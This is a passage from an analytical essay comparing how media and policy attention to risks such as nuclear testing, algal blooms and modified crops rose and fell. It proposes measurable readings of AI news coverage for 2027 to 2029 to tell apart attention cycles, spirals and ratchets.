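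The cases differ in where attention settled and in whether governments changed course. Attention to nuclear weapons almost vanished, but Finnish coverage of algae rose to a new level. European governments restricted modified crops for decades after news coverage faded, while American rules hardly changed after a larger recall.

### Incidents, institutions and opponents

Some of these differences have a plausible explanation, because in a few cases one influence changed while others stayed much the same. The test ban ended most visible nuclear tests but left the weapons in place. The Finnish network added regular news about algae that were already blooming every summer, though the blooms may also have worsened.

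Both examples suggest that the baseline of public attention depends mainly on a steady supply of things to report, which can come from incidents or from institutions that publish. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the AI institutes founded in 2023 kept working without keeping public attention high. An institution can keep a government attentive to a danger even if few citizens have heard of it.

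Incidents are not sufficient either. Climate coverage fell after 2021 even though there was plenty of extreme weather to report. Editors still have to decide that an incident is news, and they need reporters to cover it.

Organised opposition explains differences in policy better than differences in attention. The history of genetically modified crops in America suggests that opponents can make news and still lose if they lack a suitable venue. Opponents also affect attention when they produce incidents themselves, as Larry Bohlen did by sending taco shells to a laboratory.

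Eight histories are too few to show how much each of these influences matters, especially since each case is well known partly because attention to it surged. Indoor radon, which Kasperson and colleagues thought people underestimated, never produced a comparable surge in attention. A proper comparison would include such dangers to find out whether they lacked incidents, institutions or opponents.

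### Readings for AI from 2027 to 2029

Researchers will be able to gather the missing evidence on AI over the next few years, provided they decide in advance what to count. They could track a fixed set of newspapers and broadcasters and count the stories each month about AI escaping human control or causing mass deaths. Counting all stories about AI would be a poor substitute, because these will probably increase as more people use AI. Researchers also need a list of incidents that does not depend on the press, or they will miss those that journalists ignored.

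The thresholds in the table are judgements, chosen to be larger than ordinary variation from month to month.

| Period | Reading | Favours a cycle | Favours a spiral | Favours a ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Stories in months without a major incident | A steady fall, after more stories about the cost of regulation or a pause | Growth without new incidents, or newsrooms dropping the subject because rivals have | A fall that slows as official reports begin to make news |
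| 2027 compared with 2026 | Stories per incident of similar severity | Fewer | More in an upward spiral, fewer in a downward one | About the same, with more incidents on the official record |
| 2028 | The six quietest months, compared with those of 2025 | Within 25 percent | Still climbing, or well below 2025 | At least 50 percent higher |
| First half of 2029 | Quiet months, compared with the same baseline | Still within 25 percent | No settled level | Still at least 50 percent higher |

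A fall in stories per incident fits both a cycle and a downward spiral, but interviews with editors could tell them apart. An editor who says that readers stopped opening articles about AI is describing the boredom that Downs wrote about. An editor who moved a reporter off AI because two rival papers had done the same is describing a spiral, even if readers were as interested as ever.

The reading for 2028 has a different weakness, because a slow decline could look like a steady high level. If attention fell as slowly as it did for Crane and Sornette's word-of-mouth videos, it would still be at about a quarter of its post-peak level in June 2029. Between the middle of 2028 and the spring of 2029 it would drop by only about 7 percent, too little to notice in monthly counts. What prompted the stories is therefore more informative than their number. If officials in California and New York publish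 the incident reports that their states' laws require, and journalists cover them every year, these laws could do for AI what the monitoring network did for algae. If most of the stories instead mark anniversaries or refer back to September 2026, the high level is more likely part of a slow decline.

A presidential election in November 2028 will complicate that year's figures. Candidates may raise the count by arguing about AI or lower it by drawing coverage to other issues, so the comparison is worth repeating in 2029. More frequent or more serious incidents would complicate every row. If twice as many incidents produced twice as many stories, attention would simply be following the danger, as concern did in Loewenstein and Mather's nine problems.

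Policy may follow a different course from coverage. If a federal law in 2027 or 2028 gave a new agency power over advanced models, and only minor adjustments followed for years, that would favour punctuated equilibrium even if the public had stopped reading about AI. However, one such law could not establish a pattern of rare, huge changes. Another surge in coverage could not establish a regular cycle either. If a fourth surge came in 2029, the gaps would be eight, three and three years, which is less regular than the spacing of the first three peaks in the digits of π, a sequence with no cycle.
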